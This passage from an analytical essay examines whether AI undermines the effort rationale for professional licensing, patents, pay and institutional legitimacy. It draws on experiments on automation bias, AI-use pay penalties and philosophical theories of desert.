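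Experiments suggest that reviewers often fall well short of that. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to grade, along with suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. They made the suggestion wrong for 12 of 40 images. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. If every missed error did equal harm, the experienced reviewers would raise the yield in the example from 40 to 53. The inexperienced ones would leave it at 40, with no gain to society.

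Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found something similar with 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients from written cases. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI model reduced the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and showing them the model's explanations didn't help much. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, found that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI system that was more accurate than most of them. They concluded that a hospital should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, not both.

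The AI in these experiments is out of date, but reviewers may have the same difficulty with newer systems. Errors become rarer as systems improve, which probably makes people worse at spotting them. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press article, reports that Doctronic's co-founder expects AI to let doctors manage thousands more patients than they can today. A doctor who approved 400 renewals in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each.

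Legal risk can also push reviewers towards agreeing with AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a post by the doctor Azra Bihorac, described an experiment in which 652 adults acted as jurors and judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. When no AI was involved, 56.3 percent sided with the patient, compared with 72.9 percent when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. A cautious radiologist might therefore accept a flag that looks wrong. The share siding with the patient fell to 48.8 percent when the jurors learned that half the system's flags were false alarms.

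In a second experiment, about 75 percent of participants sided against a radiologist who had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Reading the scan first should also make the radiologist's check more independent, though it saves less time.

On 24 November Utah published a draft law that tries to define meaningful review. A clinician would have to assess each AI output for the individual patient before it took effect, and have the power to change or reject it. Checking only a sample wouldn't count, nor would checking afterwards or review by someone with too many cases or too little time. By this definition, the later stages of Utah's own pilots contain no meaningful review. Under the draft, systems without it could operate only through a temporary agreement with the state.

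The definition doesn't solve moral hazard, because a signature doesn't show how carefully the doctor looked. A hospital could test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a known error, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. It could then estimate q and pay reviewers for the errors they catch. Part of the effort rationale still applies here, because people need a reason to acquire the expertise to check and to keep paying attention. It justifies a licence for people who can show that they catch errors, which long medical training alone doesn't prove.

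### Legal advice

A lawyer's signature on a court filing does not guarantee that the lawyer checked it. In the American case Mata v. Avianca, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and it invented court decisions. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so the filing was signed by a colleague, who hadn't checked the cases. In 2023 the judge fined both lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars. By the end of 2025, the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court cases involving invented material, some of it submitted by people without a lawyer.

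American states generally prohibit anyone without a licence from practising law, but licensed lawyers may use AI. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers remain responsible for the work, and that how much they need to check depends on the tool and the task. Fabricated citations are easy to find, since anyone with a legal database can look them up, but a plausible misreading of a real case is harder to catch.

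Companies that sell AI legal advice directly to the public are also subject to consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission said DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. In 2025 it ordered the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. Such orders protect clients from false advertising but don't require the provider to be human.

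England has tried something closer to licensing an AI service. In 2025 its Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help people recover small debts through the courts. The client has to approve each step, the system isn't allowed to propose case law, and named solicitors are accountable for its mistakes. Hiring a lawyer is seldom worthwhile for a creditor owed 500 pounds, so the realistic alternative to Garfield is often no legal help. In such cases, a ban would lose the whole benefit of the AI service, not just the 20 by which it beats the licensed human in the earlier example.

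### What to license

Legislators are considering very different answers. Tanner reported that American states introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law by the end of July. Nevada forbids AI systems from providing mental healthcare, with fines of up to $15,000, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. Texas lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they tell the patient and review the records, according to a legislative update from the American Medical Association.

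The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, wants states to license companies that treat patients through AI. Its model bill, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), argues that without a licence such services can't get reimbursement, so patients have to pay cash and poorer people miss out. The bill requires insurance, which supports the liability rationale. Iowa and Idaho considered earlier versions, but neither state passed one.

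But the September version weakens both checking and liability, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). If a state doesn't decide within 90 days, the company automatically gets a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. The bill also caps some damages for companies in a state's trial programme. In the earlier example, a cap that reduced the company's expected payments from 50 to 10 would make a harmful service look worthwhile.

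The AMA opposes licensing AI as a physician (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*), but it accepts authorising a system to perform a defined function once the system has been shown to perform it well. This is the better model, because a human licence relies on the assumption that someone who passes a medical examination can handle many problems that weren't on it. That is usually true of people but may not be true of AI, which could do very well on the examination and still fail at something a student would find easy.

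Joshua Sharfstein, a former Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official, also objects to treating AI agents like clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026). He points out that an agent is "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people in a day than any clinician. A fault in one model reaches every patient who uses it, but so does a correction, which is an advantage over having to retrain thousands of doctors. Approval has to apply to a particular version, since a developer can change the system after the test. The FDA would be the obvious body to do this testing, but PYMNTS reported that the agency plans to take a hands-off approach to AI prescribing for now and has authorised no AI chatbots.

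Licensing the human supervisor instead of the AI means a board can still discipline someone, and it may preserve some human influence over the work. It is a good choice where tests show that supervisors catch errors. Otherwise, it adds the cost of a signature and blames someone who couldn't have prevented the harm.

Liability puts the cost of harm on whoever can fix the system. Utah's draft would treat anyone who controls an autonomous system, including its developer, as a healthcare provider, and a patient could recover full damages from any one of them. Insurers might do some of the regulator's job by charging more for systems that cause more claims. But they need data on past claims to set prices, and the losses from a fault that injures thousands of patients at once could be too large to insure. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators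 for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies.

Certification would be the mildest option. A public body tests services and publishes the results, and people remain free to use one that failed or never applied. Milton Friedman favoured this over licensing for human professionals in 1962. If clients understand the certificate, it solves the problem in the original example, because trained providers can prove their quality and charge for it without a ban on the cheaper service. Certification would suit Nolla's acne creams, since a patient can see within a few months whether the treatment works and can stop if it doesn't. It would be a poor way to regulate blood thinners, because the first sign that the AI missed something could be a haemorrhage.

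## Whether rewards can be deserved without effort

An inventor or a chief executive may claim to deserve a reward even if they can't show that it makes anyone work harder. An incentive is meant to change what someone will do, whereas people deserve a payment for what they have already done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* warns that people commonly confuse the two. Someone can therefore deserve a payment they didn't need as an incentive. A chemist who spends years on a vaccine, and would have done it for nothing, still seems to deserve something for it.

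Entitlement differs from desert because it comes from a rule. A passer-by who catches a criminal by accident may be entitled to the advertised reward without deserving it. Desert needs a reason that would hold even if no rule existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* calls this reason the "desert base". AI makes it harder to find, since the person claiming the reward may have done very little.

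### A hobbyist, a mathematician and an investor

Suppose an AI system proves a famous theorem. A hobbyist typed the single prompt that started it, and an investor paid 10 million for the computers. A mathematician had already worked on the same theorem for ten years without finishing a proof. According to most modern theories of desert, people deserve rewards for their effort, their contribution, or the costs they bore. Investors usually also cite the risk they took.

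If desert depends on effort, the mathematician has by far the best claim and the hobbyist has almost none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the effort usually has to be aimed at a worthwhile goal. The mathematician's goal was worthwhile when she started, but she would deserve much less for spending another ten years trying to be first.

It's harder to say what the mathematician deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an athlete who trains for years for a competition, which the organisers cancel at the last minute. She deserved a chance to compete, but not the medal. Similarly, the mathematician may deserve respect and fair consideration for her next job, but not a prize for a theorem she didn't prove.

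In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999, first published 1971) doubts that effort makes anyone deserving, because people's willingness to try depends partly on talents and an upbringing they did nothing to earn. But everything people do depends on something they didn't earn, so this argument seems to prove that nobody deserves anything. Wu replies, in a thesis on desert, that people are deserving because they make the effort, not because they have the ability to make it.

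The hobbyist's best argument is that he contributed the prompt. But if the theorem is famous, somebody else would probably have typed much the same thing the next day, so he only got the proof a day sooner. He would have contributed far more by asking about an obscure problem that nobody else had thought to give the machine. On this view, prompts deserve the least reward for the problems with the most famous prizes.

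The investor could have lost her 10 million. Taking a risk isn't enough to deserve a reward, or roulette players would deserve their winnings, but she risked her money to fund something useful. If one such project in five succeeds, investors spend an average of 50 million for each success, and a reward of 50 million plus something for the wait would compensate them. A much larger reward, such as 500 million, would need another justification.

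Large investors can also spread their risk. A company that gives its system 4,000 problems, as OpenAI did, will solve some of them even if it can't predict which. The mathematician spent ten years on one problem and can't get those years back. Her salary protected her from some of that risk, but if bearing risk deserves a reward, her claim may well be stronger than the investor's, even though patents and prizes for the finished result would give her nothing.

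Real cases are less clear-cut. Levent Alpöge deserves much more than the hobbyist because he supplied the initial strategy for Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Labour and personality

John Locke's 1689 argument for property might support a right to own what an AI system produces. Locke argued that people own their labour, so someone who works on a thing that nobody owns gains a right to it, as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others. Hughes (1988) distinguishes two readings of this argument in *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property*. The first is that society grants property because it has to reward people to get them to work. This reading fails when no reward is needed to get the work done. The second is that people have a right to what they worked on whether or not they needed the encouragement.

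The second reading needs an explanation of why work should create ownership. The philosopher Robert Nozick wondered whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea then owns the sea or has just wasted the juice. He answered that labour usually makes things more valuable. Law & Liberty's *Why Intellectual Property Rights?* defends patents and copyrights on similar grounds, as rights to what people create through "productive, value-creating labor".

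If added value matters rather than toil, the owner of a machine may have a claim to what it produces. Locke wrote that the grass his horse had eaten was his property. By analogy, the proof might belong to whoever owns the AI system. That would favour its developer over a hobbyist who rented it for an evening, although the rental contract could give the hobbyist the output.

But any number of people can use a proof, whereas a horse that eats grass leaves none for anyone else. Edwin Hettinger made this objection to intellectual property in 1989. *Hettinger v. Paine* (C4SIF, 2022) summarises his argument: it is hard to see why one person should control something that everyone could use at once. He also argued that most of an idea's value comes from earlier thinkers. If ten people lift a car, the last to arrive shouldn't get all the credit, even if the other nine couldn't have lifted it without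 them. And if labour does deserve a reward, it could be thanks, a fee or public recognition rather than property.

These objections are stronger when AI does the work. The hobbyist added one line to centuries of mathematics, and even thanks might be more than that contribution deserves. Mossoff (2012), in *Saving Locke from Marx*, replies that Hettinger misread Locke, who was not trying to divide up economic value. On Mossoff's reading, labour means productive activity, including thought, that helps people to flourish. That is a good defence of rewarding an engineer who thought hard about a design, but it doesn't justify rewarding someone who left the thinking to a machine.

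Nozick's own defence of patents also weakens. He argued that a patent takes nothing from others if they would not otherwise have had the invention. Since someone else would eventually have found it, he thought a patent should last roughly as long as that would have taken. By that rule, if a competitor's AI system would have found a patented molecule within a month, the patent should last about a month.

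The other argument comes from Hegel, who thought people need property to give their will an existence outside themselves. In his *Philosophy of Right*, talents and learning belong to the mind, but a person can express them in something external, which can then be owned and sold like other things. In a passage Hughes quotes, Hegel writes that a thing is mine "only insofar as I put my will into it".

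It is unclear how much of a person's will goes into a prompt. Hegel thought a person could take possession of an object just by marking it, so perhaps the hobbyist needs only to claim the proof as his. But then anyone who pressed a button would have as good a claim as someone who worked for years. If the work has to express its owner's personality, a novelist who spent a year rewriting an AI draft could qualify, but the hobbyist couldn't, because the system would have given much the same proof to anyone who asked.

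Hegel's theory also may not require intellectual property at all. Schroeder's *Unnatural Rights* argues that Hegel gave it no special role and left the state to decide whether to have it. Rose's *The Priority of Intellectual Production and Creation* (2026) gives intellectual creation a much more central place in Hegel's account. Even if Rose is right, the theory would give the hobbyist little support, because the hobbyist created very little.

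Philosophers allow that things other than people can be deserving, as when someone says that an ancient city deserves to survive, so perhaps the AI system itself deserves the reward. But deserving to survive is very different from deserving an income. Gabison (2024), in *The Soul of Inventorship in the Patent System*, examined four theories, including the labour and personality theories, and found little support in any of them for crediting inventions to AI.

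### The people whose work trained the AI

An AI system can prove theorems only because it learned from what people wrote. If contribution deserves a reward, those writers seem to have a better claim than the hobbyist. The mathematician is probably one of them, since she would have published partial results during her ten years.

The Acton Institute (2007), an American free-market think tank, replied to Hettinger that everyone who contributed to a product could, in principle, get their due through free exchange. That is reasonable when an engineer buys a textbook, but Richardson (2026), in *The human struggle can no longer be the point of research*, points out that some publishers license academic research to AI companies without paying the authors. The publisher and the company trade freely, but the author may have signed over the rights years earlier, when nobody could have known what they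 would be worth to an AI company.

AI companies could answer that human mathematicians also learn from other people's papers without paying the authors. However, academics publish largely for the credit, and they lose it if an AI system uses a method without naming its source.

Even if the people who wrote a model's training data deserve money, it would be hard to divide. Suppose there are ten million of them, the model earns $1 billion a year, and they deserve half of that. Each would get $50 a year on average. Some contributed much more than others, but there is no good way to measure how much, because the model depends on the papers as a whole and would hardly change if any one were removed.

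This makes a tax on AI income more practical than individual payments, and the money could go to research or the public. Credit is easier to assign when a proof clearly relies on particular earlier work, as the Navier-Stokes proof relied on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's research programme. The authors' contribution also reduces what the investor and the developer can claim to deserve, even if nobody can work out exactly what each author is owed.

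### Rawls on incentives, and Cohen's kidnapper

Rawls defended some high pay without claiming that anyone deserves it. Under his difference principle, inequalities in income are just only if they benefit the worst off. He thought higher pay should cover the cost of training and attract people to the jobs where society most needs them.

Suppose everyone would receive 20 under equal pay. If paying engineers 60 leads more people to train as engineers and work harder, which leaves the poorest with 25, the principle allows it. But if raising engineers' pay to 80 would produce no more engineering and leave the poorest with 24, the extra 20 is unjust under the principle.

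The philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted the principle but thought it allowed much less inequality than Rawls supposed. His *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991) starts with Britain's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Defenders of the cut argued that talented people would work harder at the lower rate and that the poor would benefit. Cohen didn't dispute these claims, but he asked whose choices made them true.

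He compared this with an argument for paying a ransom. Children should be with their parents, this kidnapper will return the child only for money, and so the parents should pay. A friend of the family could make this argument innocently, but the kidnapper could not, because he took the child.

Cohen then imagined a rich person telling a poor one that if the tax goes back up, the rich will work less and the poor will be worse off. The poor person could fairly ask why the rich person would work less. Cohen argued that if well-paid people believed in the difference principle themselves, they wouldn't need the extra money to do the work. He did not think they are as bad as kidnappers.

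Cohen gave the example of a doctor who could earn £40,000 in a hospital post, though £15,000 would cover what the job strictly requires and any special burdens. He argued that a doctor who sincerely believes inequality must help the worst off should take the £15,000 and leave the other £25,000 for socially useful purposes. He did not object to extra pay for especially unpleasant work.

Samuel Scheffler objected that people may be unable to work their hardest just by deciding to, as some runners need a rival to run their best times. Cohen admitted that he hadn't shown otherwise. He also said his argument would not apply if the rich claimed to deserve their pay or to have a right to what the market offers. That exception matters less if AI does their work, because they then also have a weaker claim to deserve their pay for effort or contribution.

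Now suppose AI can do everything the engineers did, at negligible cost. The engineers can no longer make anyone worse off by refusing to work, just as a kidnapper has no leverage once the hostage is free. Paying them 60 no longer helps the poorest, who would still have 25 if engineers also earned 25. The government could also share out the 35 it saved on each engineer. The high pay is therefore unjust under Rawls's own principle, even without Cohen's argument.

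For now, this conclusion applies only to part of most people's work. Engineers who choose good problems and catch an AI system's mistakes still help others, and Rawls would allow extra pay if they needed it to do that work well. People who trained under the old rules may have a further claim. Rawls thought someone who has done their share in a just system has a right to what they were promised. A doctor who borrowed heavily to qualify could reasonably ask for help with the debt, but a student who hasn't started training couldn't reasonably ask for the same salary.

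### Whether the permission passes to owners of capital

Rawls gave entrepreneurs as an example of a permitted inequality: their better prospects are just if they speed up innovation and this helps unskilled workers. He said he would not consider how far this was true. Someone has to pay for computers and drug trials, so the same argument could now justify high returns for whoever pays for them.

The machine in an earlier example produced output worth 200 and cost 100 to build and 20 to run. Suppose its owner would build it for 130 but receives 190. The first 120 covers costs, and the next 10 is the profit the owner needs to go ahead. The owner would build the machine without the other 60, so the difference principle doesn't permit that extra payment if the money could help the poorest instead.

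Cohen deliberately left returns to capital out of his lectures, but his objection applies to at least part of those returns. The 120 pays for chips, electricity and builders, which cost money regardless of the owner's attitude. The next 10 is necessary only because this owner insists on it.

Owners of capital are also easier to replace than people with talent. Only a surgeon can use her own skill, but a public fund could own the machine. The fund would pay the 120 and, if it ran the machine as well as a private owner, keep 80 for the public. A private owner who receives 190 leaves the public only 10, so everyone else would be better off with public ownership unless the fund wasted more than 70 of the output. If competition pushed the private owner's payment down to 130, the public would get 70, and a fund that wasted more than 10 would leave the public worse off.

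So the permission can apply to owners of capital, but only for as much reward as it takes to get them to invest, and only if no other form of ownership would do more for the poorest. Rawls also required that better-paid positions be open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity, which is hard to achieve if most of the machines' owners inherited them.

### Struggle for its own sake

Some people think the struggle itself is valuable. If so, institutions might keep rewarding effort for the sake of the person who makes it, even if a machine could produce the same result.

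Richardson describes a panel discussion on AI where business school academics believed that hard thinking develops abilities people can't acquire otherwise, and that part of a work's value lies in the difficulty of producing it. He agrees about the abilities, at least for new researchers, who have to wrestle with the literature and learn from failure. But he thinks the effort behind a finished result has no bearing on its value, since nobody would reject a correct cancer diagnosis just because software helped make it.

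One commenter on the essay objected that the points where a scholar struggles often become the start of the next project. Another, who works in genomics, said researchers in that field also argue about models that predict well without improving anyone's understanding. These are good reasons for established researchers to keep doing some work themselves. They are also reasons to value what the struggle produces, such as a new idea or a better understanding, so they amount to a new version of the effort rationale.

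If struggle is good for the person regardless of what it produces, it's not clear why anyone else should pay for it. People run marathons at their own expense and still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. Cohen observed that the desire to achieve something, or to outshine others, can make people work extremely hard without being paid.

People need time and an income to take on a difficult problem, and a society might reasonably help with that. It already pays for schools, where children do sums that a calculator could do faster. But this is an argument for supporting an education or a pastime, not for granting a monopoly or a high wage. Cohen's test is useful here, because a chemist could hardly ask a patient to pay more for a patented drug so that the chemist's work would stay challenging.

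Support for someone struggling with a problem should therefore depend on what they need to take part, not on what the result would sell for. A grant covering a year's living costs would give the mathematician time to work through the AI system's proof, and it would be the same size whether or not the theorem carried a million-dollar prize.

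## Loss of legitimacy

An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people believe it is entitled to their compliance. People who believe this may go on accepting the institution long after philosophers have found fault with every argument for it. Legitimacy in the normative sense requires that the institution really is entitled to compliance, whatever people believe. The claim that AI will make patents, prizes, academic credit, promotion contests and professional licences lose their legitimacy is a prediction about belief, so it could come true even if that belief was never well founded.

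The German sociologist Max Weber thought that no system of authority relied only on people obeying out of habit, fear or self-interest. He described three beliefs that can also support one: belief in tradition, in an exceptional leader, or in properly enacted rules. Patents depend mostly on belief in rules. Someone who thinks the patent office followed the law can accept a patent without having a view on how hard the inventor worked.

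In 1991 the political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber had reduced legitimacy to whatever people believe. Beetham argued that power is legitimate only if it follows rules, those rules can be justified by beliefs that the powerful and the powerless share, and the powerless show consent by their actions. The shared belief is often about effort. If a manager and her juniors all think that hard work should lead to promotion, the juniors have a reason to accept her higher salary.

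Mark Suchman (1995) defined legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are proper. *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* (Lovén, 2026) applies this definition to journals and universities, which are legitimate if the people who rely on their certificates think the certificates are accurate. Suchman also described a deeper kind of acceptance, in which people can't imagine doing without the institution. Someone who has never wondered why doctors need licences is unlikely to turn against licensing because one justification for it has failed.

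The argument that AI will destroy this acceptance has five premises:

1. People accept these institutions partly because they believe the rewards follow effort.
2. AI makes that belief false.
3. People notice.
4. They then withdraw their acceptance.
5. No other justification takes the place of effort.

### Luck, merit and effort

The best evidence on the first premise comes from experiments in which people divide other people's earnings. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden hired workers online for short tasks and paired them. One worker in each pair provisionally received 6 dollars and the other nothing. About 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians then each decided whether to redistribute the money in one pair, and the workers were paid accordingly.

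When a lottery had picked the winner, 53.5 percent of Americans and 78.4 percent of Norwegians split the money equally between winner and loser. When the winner had been the more productive worker, only 15.3 and 35.6 percent did. A third group also judged lottery winners, but each dollar they gave to the loser cost the winner two. The shares choosing an equal split hardly changed, at 58.1 percent of Americans and 76.0 percent of Norwegians.

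These results count against the view that public support depends on the effort rationale, which is an argument about efficiency. The participants were willing to waste money to make the outcome fair. They also knew that the workers hadn't heard about the payments in advance, so the 6 dollars could not have made anyone work harder. Most still let the more productive worker keep more. They seem to have been rewarding desert, and people who think this way may not care that a reward no longer works as an incentive, as long as they believe the winner earned it.

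The participants knew who had produced more but not who had tried harder. An engineer who uses AI to finish twice as much work has produced more, but the experiment can't show whether people would treat her as deserving or merely lucky.

Almås and colleagues estimate that 37.5 percent of Americans and 42.5 percent of Norwegians accept inequality that comes from productivity but not from luck. Another 29.4 percent of Americans and 13.8 percent of Norwegians accept both. So even if AI made the result of every contest a matter of luck and everyone noticed, only about four in ten people would have a reason to stop accepting the resulting inequality. The share may be smaller among future managers, since *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) found that MBA students were less likely than the wider population to accept only inequality that comes from productivity.

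In *Inequality Aversion in AI-Assisted Routine and Creative Work*, Campigotto, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2025) designed a version of the experiment in which some workers have a chatbot. Workers count zeros in a grid or write a short story for children. The people who divide the money learn which worker did better and which relied more on AI. The researchers expected AI to make no difference to how people divide earnings from counting, but to make them redistribute more of the earnings from stories, where using AI might look like cheating.

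### Pay cuts for using AI

In *People Reduce Workers' Compensation for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 3,846 participants across 11 studies to set workers' pay. Participants paid workers who used AI less than those who didn't, with both real and imaginary bonuses. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 13 studies and 4,956 participants in *The AI Penalty*, and found lower pay for AI users across different tasks, forms of payment and perceptions of the work's quality.

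Participants paid AI users less partly because they thought those workers had made less effort. They also cared about agency, or how much of the central idea came from the worker. Workers who kept creative control of the main task recovered most of the lost pay. Effort alone can't easily explain the results, because a human helper presumably saves effort too, yet help from another person raised pay in the 2025 studies.

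Some people will pay to punish AI users. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) had workers count small pictures in five grids for a bonus of up to £1. Some could look up an AI system's answer, which was always correct. Then 491 people in Britain each had 40 pence, which they could keep or spend on destroying part of the bonus of workers who had got every answer right. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of the bonus.

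Participants destroyed about 10 percent of the bonus of workers who had no access to AI, and 36 percent of the bonus of those who had used AI for all five grids, even though the experiment permitted it. Destroying 36 percent of a bonus cost them only about seven pence, so it's hard to know how many people would give up a day's pay to punish a colleague.

Participants who often used AI themselves increased their punishment less as the worker's use of AI rose. If using AI changes people's idea of fairness, the penalty should fade as more people use it. But some people may avoid AI because they already disapprove of it, and their disapproval could last much longer.

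People can be penalized for using AI for reasons other than effort. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The best could win a second job at double the pay, and an evaluator's ratings guided who got it. When the evaluator could see how often workers switched to the AI's answer, workers switched less often, in 26.2 percent of cases instead of 30.5 percent, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent.

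The workers' fears were reasonable. When some of them later rated other workers, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, although their own pay depended only on choosing an accurate partner. Almog also let workers choose which trait the public feedback on their profiles would emphasise. When that feedback would also reveal their use of AI, the share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled. They seem to have worried more about looking unsure of themselves than about looking lazy.

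*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* reports four experiments with 4,439 people in which observers judged AI users to be less competent and less motivated. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes an employee whose managers came to assume AI had done all his good work. He thinks this assumption stalled a promotion.

All of this supports the first premise but counts against the fourth. Someone who cuts a colleague's bonus for using AI still believes in bonuses and is trying to make them follow effort again. In these experiments, people withdrew their approval from the person who won the reward, but they weren't given the option of abolishing the reward.

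### Whether people notice

The second premise is only partly true so far, because people still choose tasks and check results. The difficulty with the third is that AI users have good reasons to hide what they do. Lu and colleagues cite figures showing that scientists seldom disclose their use of AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that even AI reviewers rated a paper lower if its authors stated that AI had done all the work, though not if they said that it had only assisted.

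Concealing AI use might protect an institution for a while, but it also makes people more suspicious. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, workers who said they hadn't used AI lost 11.5 percent of their bonus, while workers who participants knew hadn't used it lost 9.7 percent. The difference is small, but it means doubts about AI use can reduce the reward for people who did the work themselves.

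People can also misjudge a reward for decades. In 2014 Sorapop Kiatpongsan and Michael Norton reported that Americans thought the chief executive of a large company earned about 30 times as much as an unskilled worker, when the actual ratio was around 354. Even 30 was far above the ratio of 7 that people considered ideal. Boards went on paying these salaries anyway, so very high executive pay can evidently continue even if the public doesn't think it fair.

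### Ceremonies that outlast their purpose

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt a procedure because others expect it. If the procedure gets in the way of the work, they keep it for show and do the work separately. Such organisations also avoid close inspection and rely on everyone's assumption that colleagues act in good faith. Schools, for instance, check teachers' certificates carefully but seldom check what happens in the classroom.

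Something similar could happen with AI. A hiring committee could keep counting candidates' papers even if the candidates had barely read them, and a pharmacy could keep asking for a doctor's name on prescriptions that no doctor has seen. The second premise would then be true and the fourth false, because everyone would have a reason to keep up these formalities and little reason to question them.

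An empty procedure can still lose its legitimacy under Meyer and Rowan's argument. British army officers bought their ranks for about two centuries, and it was well known that a rich man could be promoted over an abler one. The government ended the practice in 1871, after the Crimean War exposed the army's failings and Prussia's victory over France showed what a professional army could do. It compensated officers for what they had paid, which made the reform easier for them to accept.

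The Netherlands abolished patents in 1869 because free traders had persuaded politicians that patents were harmful monopolies. It restored them in 1912, largely under pressure from countries that had kept theirs. The dispute was mostly about trade and had little to do with how hard inventors worked.

The guilds of the City of London once controlled who could practise a trade in the city. They lost that power and survive mainly as charities and social clubs. Outsiders have little reason to abolish them because the guilds no longer raise the prices outsiders pay. The March of Dimes, an American charity founded to defeat polio, turned to birth defects and infant mortality once vaccines had largely defeated the disease.

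Credit-rating agencies are a less comforting case. Companies pay them to rate their debt, and Lovén notes that ratings of ordinary corporate debt stayed informative for three decades because the agencies had a reputation to protect. That incentive failed with complex mortgage products, whose sellers could shop around for a good rating. Regulators had also written ratings into their rules, so investors needed them whether or not they were accurate. The 2008 financial crisis badly damaged trust in the agencies, but the largest still dominate the business.

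An institution can survive when few people believe it is legitimate if the law requires people to use it or if it places little burden on outsiders. It is in more danger when it becomes a heavy burden on people with political influence and they can see a better alternative. By this reasoning, a licence that reserves simple work for professionals is vulnerable once AI can do the work for a fraction of the price. But clients would object to the price, and they might object just as strongly if the professionals worked very hard.

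### Eroded expertise and abundant judgement

There are two recent arguments that AI will undermine institutions for reasons unrelated to incentives. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions" even when people use it as its designers intended. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law, medicine or education.

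They describe three ways this happens. People hand skilled work to machines and lose the skill. Automating decisions removes the moments when someone might have objected. And people who deal with machines instead of each other lose the personal ties that make them care about a common purpose.

There is some evidence for the loss of skill. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Other changes at the centres might explain part of the fall.

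This mechanism can operate even if no reward has failed. A judge with a good salary and a strong sense of duty could still lose the ability to analyse a case after years of approving AI drafts. Conversely, chemists could remain excellent at chemistry after patents had stopped encouraging them to invent.

The argument's weakness is that it treats the damage as almost inevitable. Hartzog and Silbey themselves call the ability to adapt the "real superpower" of institutions, and they give the March of Dimes as an example. The computer science conference that now requires authors to explain their papers on video is trying to preserve expertise without banning AI. That attempt may fail, but it shows that the effect of AI depends partly on the rules for using it.

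*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that AI now produces judgement that looks competent, such as a peer review or a medical assessment, at almost no cost, whereas a common view in economics is that AI lowers the price of prediction while human judgement stays scarce. Courts, journals and licensing bodies exist to produce judgements people can trust, so they now compete with AI. The companion paper on science calls AI's output a "counterfeit" of judgement because nobody has verified it.

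On this account, a journal damages its legitimacy each time it publishes something that nobody has properly checked. Lovén adds that a community will stop trusting an institution that delegates too much judgement to AI, and calls this limit "integration capacity". For professions, the problem is that a licence certifies a person's judgement when much of the judgement now comes from a machine. Lovén suggests licensing particular ways of working with AI instead, much as pilots need a separate rating for some types of aircraft.

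The most obvious objection is that AI can also check work. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) acknowledges that capable agents should make it easier to validate results, but replies that an AI system can't supply a measurement nobody has made, and that public legitimacy still has to come from an institution. A second objection is that the theory adds little. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) argues that economics and research on organisations already explain what happens when evaluation takes little effort. The word "counterfeit" also fits badly when the AI's judgement is right and a computer can confirm it, as with a proof in Lean.

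Nobody has tested the idea of a limit, either. Lovén proposes measuring it by how often people dissent from an institution's decisions and how many choose a human-only service where one is available, but knows of no one who systematically collects these figures for science.

### What polls can show

Pollsters measure trust in institutions but rarely ask why people have it. In 2025 Gallup and the Lumina Foundation found that 42 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education. The figure had been 57 percent in 2015 and 36 percent in both 2023 and 2024. Most of the decline therefore came before students and academics had widespread access to capable AI, and confidence rose in a year when they were using it heavily. People who lacked confidence mostly complained about political agendas, irrelevant teaching and cost.

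Trust in doctors has fallen more steeply. The share of Americans who told Gallup that doctors had high ethical standards dropped from 77 percent in 2020 to 53 percent in 2024. The pandemic is a more likely cause than AI, since few patients would have known if their doctor had used it.

Patents hardly feature in opinion polls, perhaps because most people have never had to form a view of them. On pay, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) suggests that smaller pay cheques may explain the sabotage. These workers' resistance to AI is different from rejecting the idea that good work should earn a raise.

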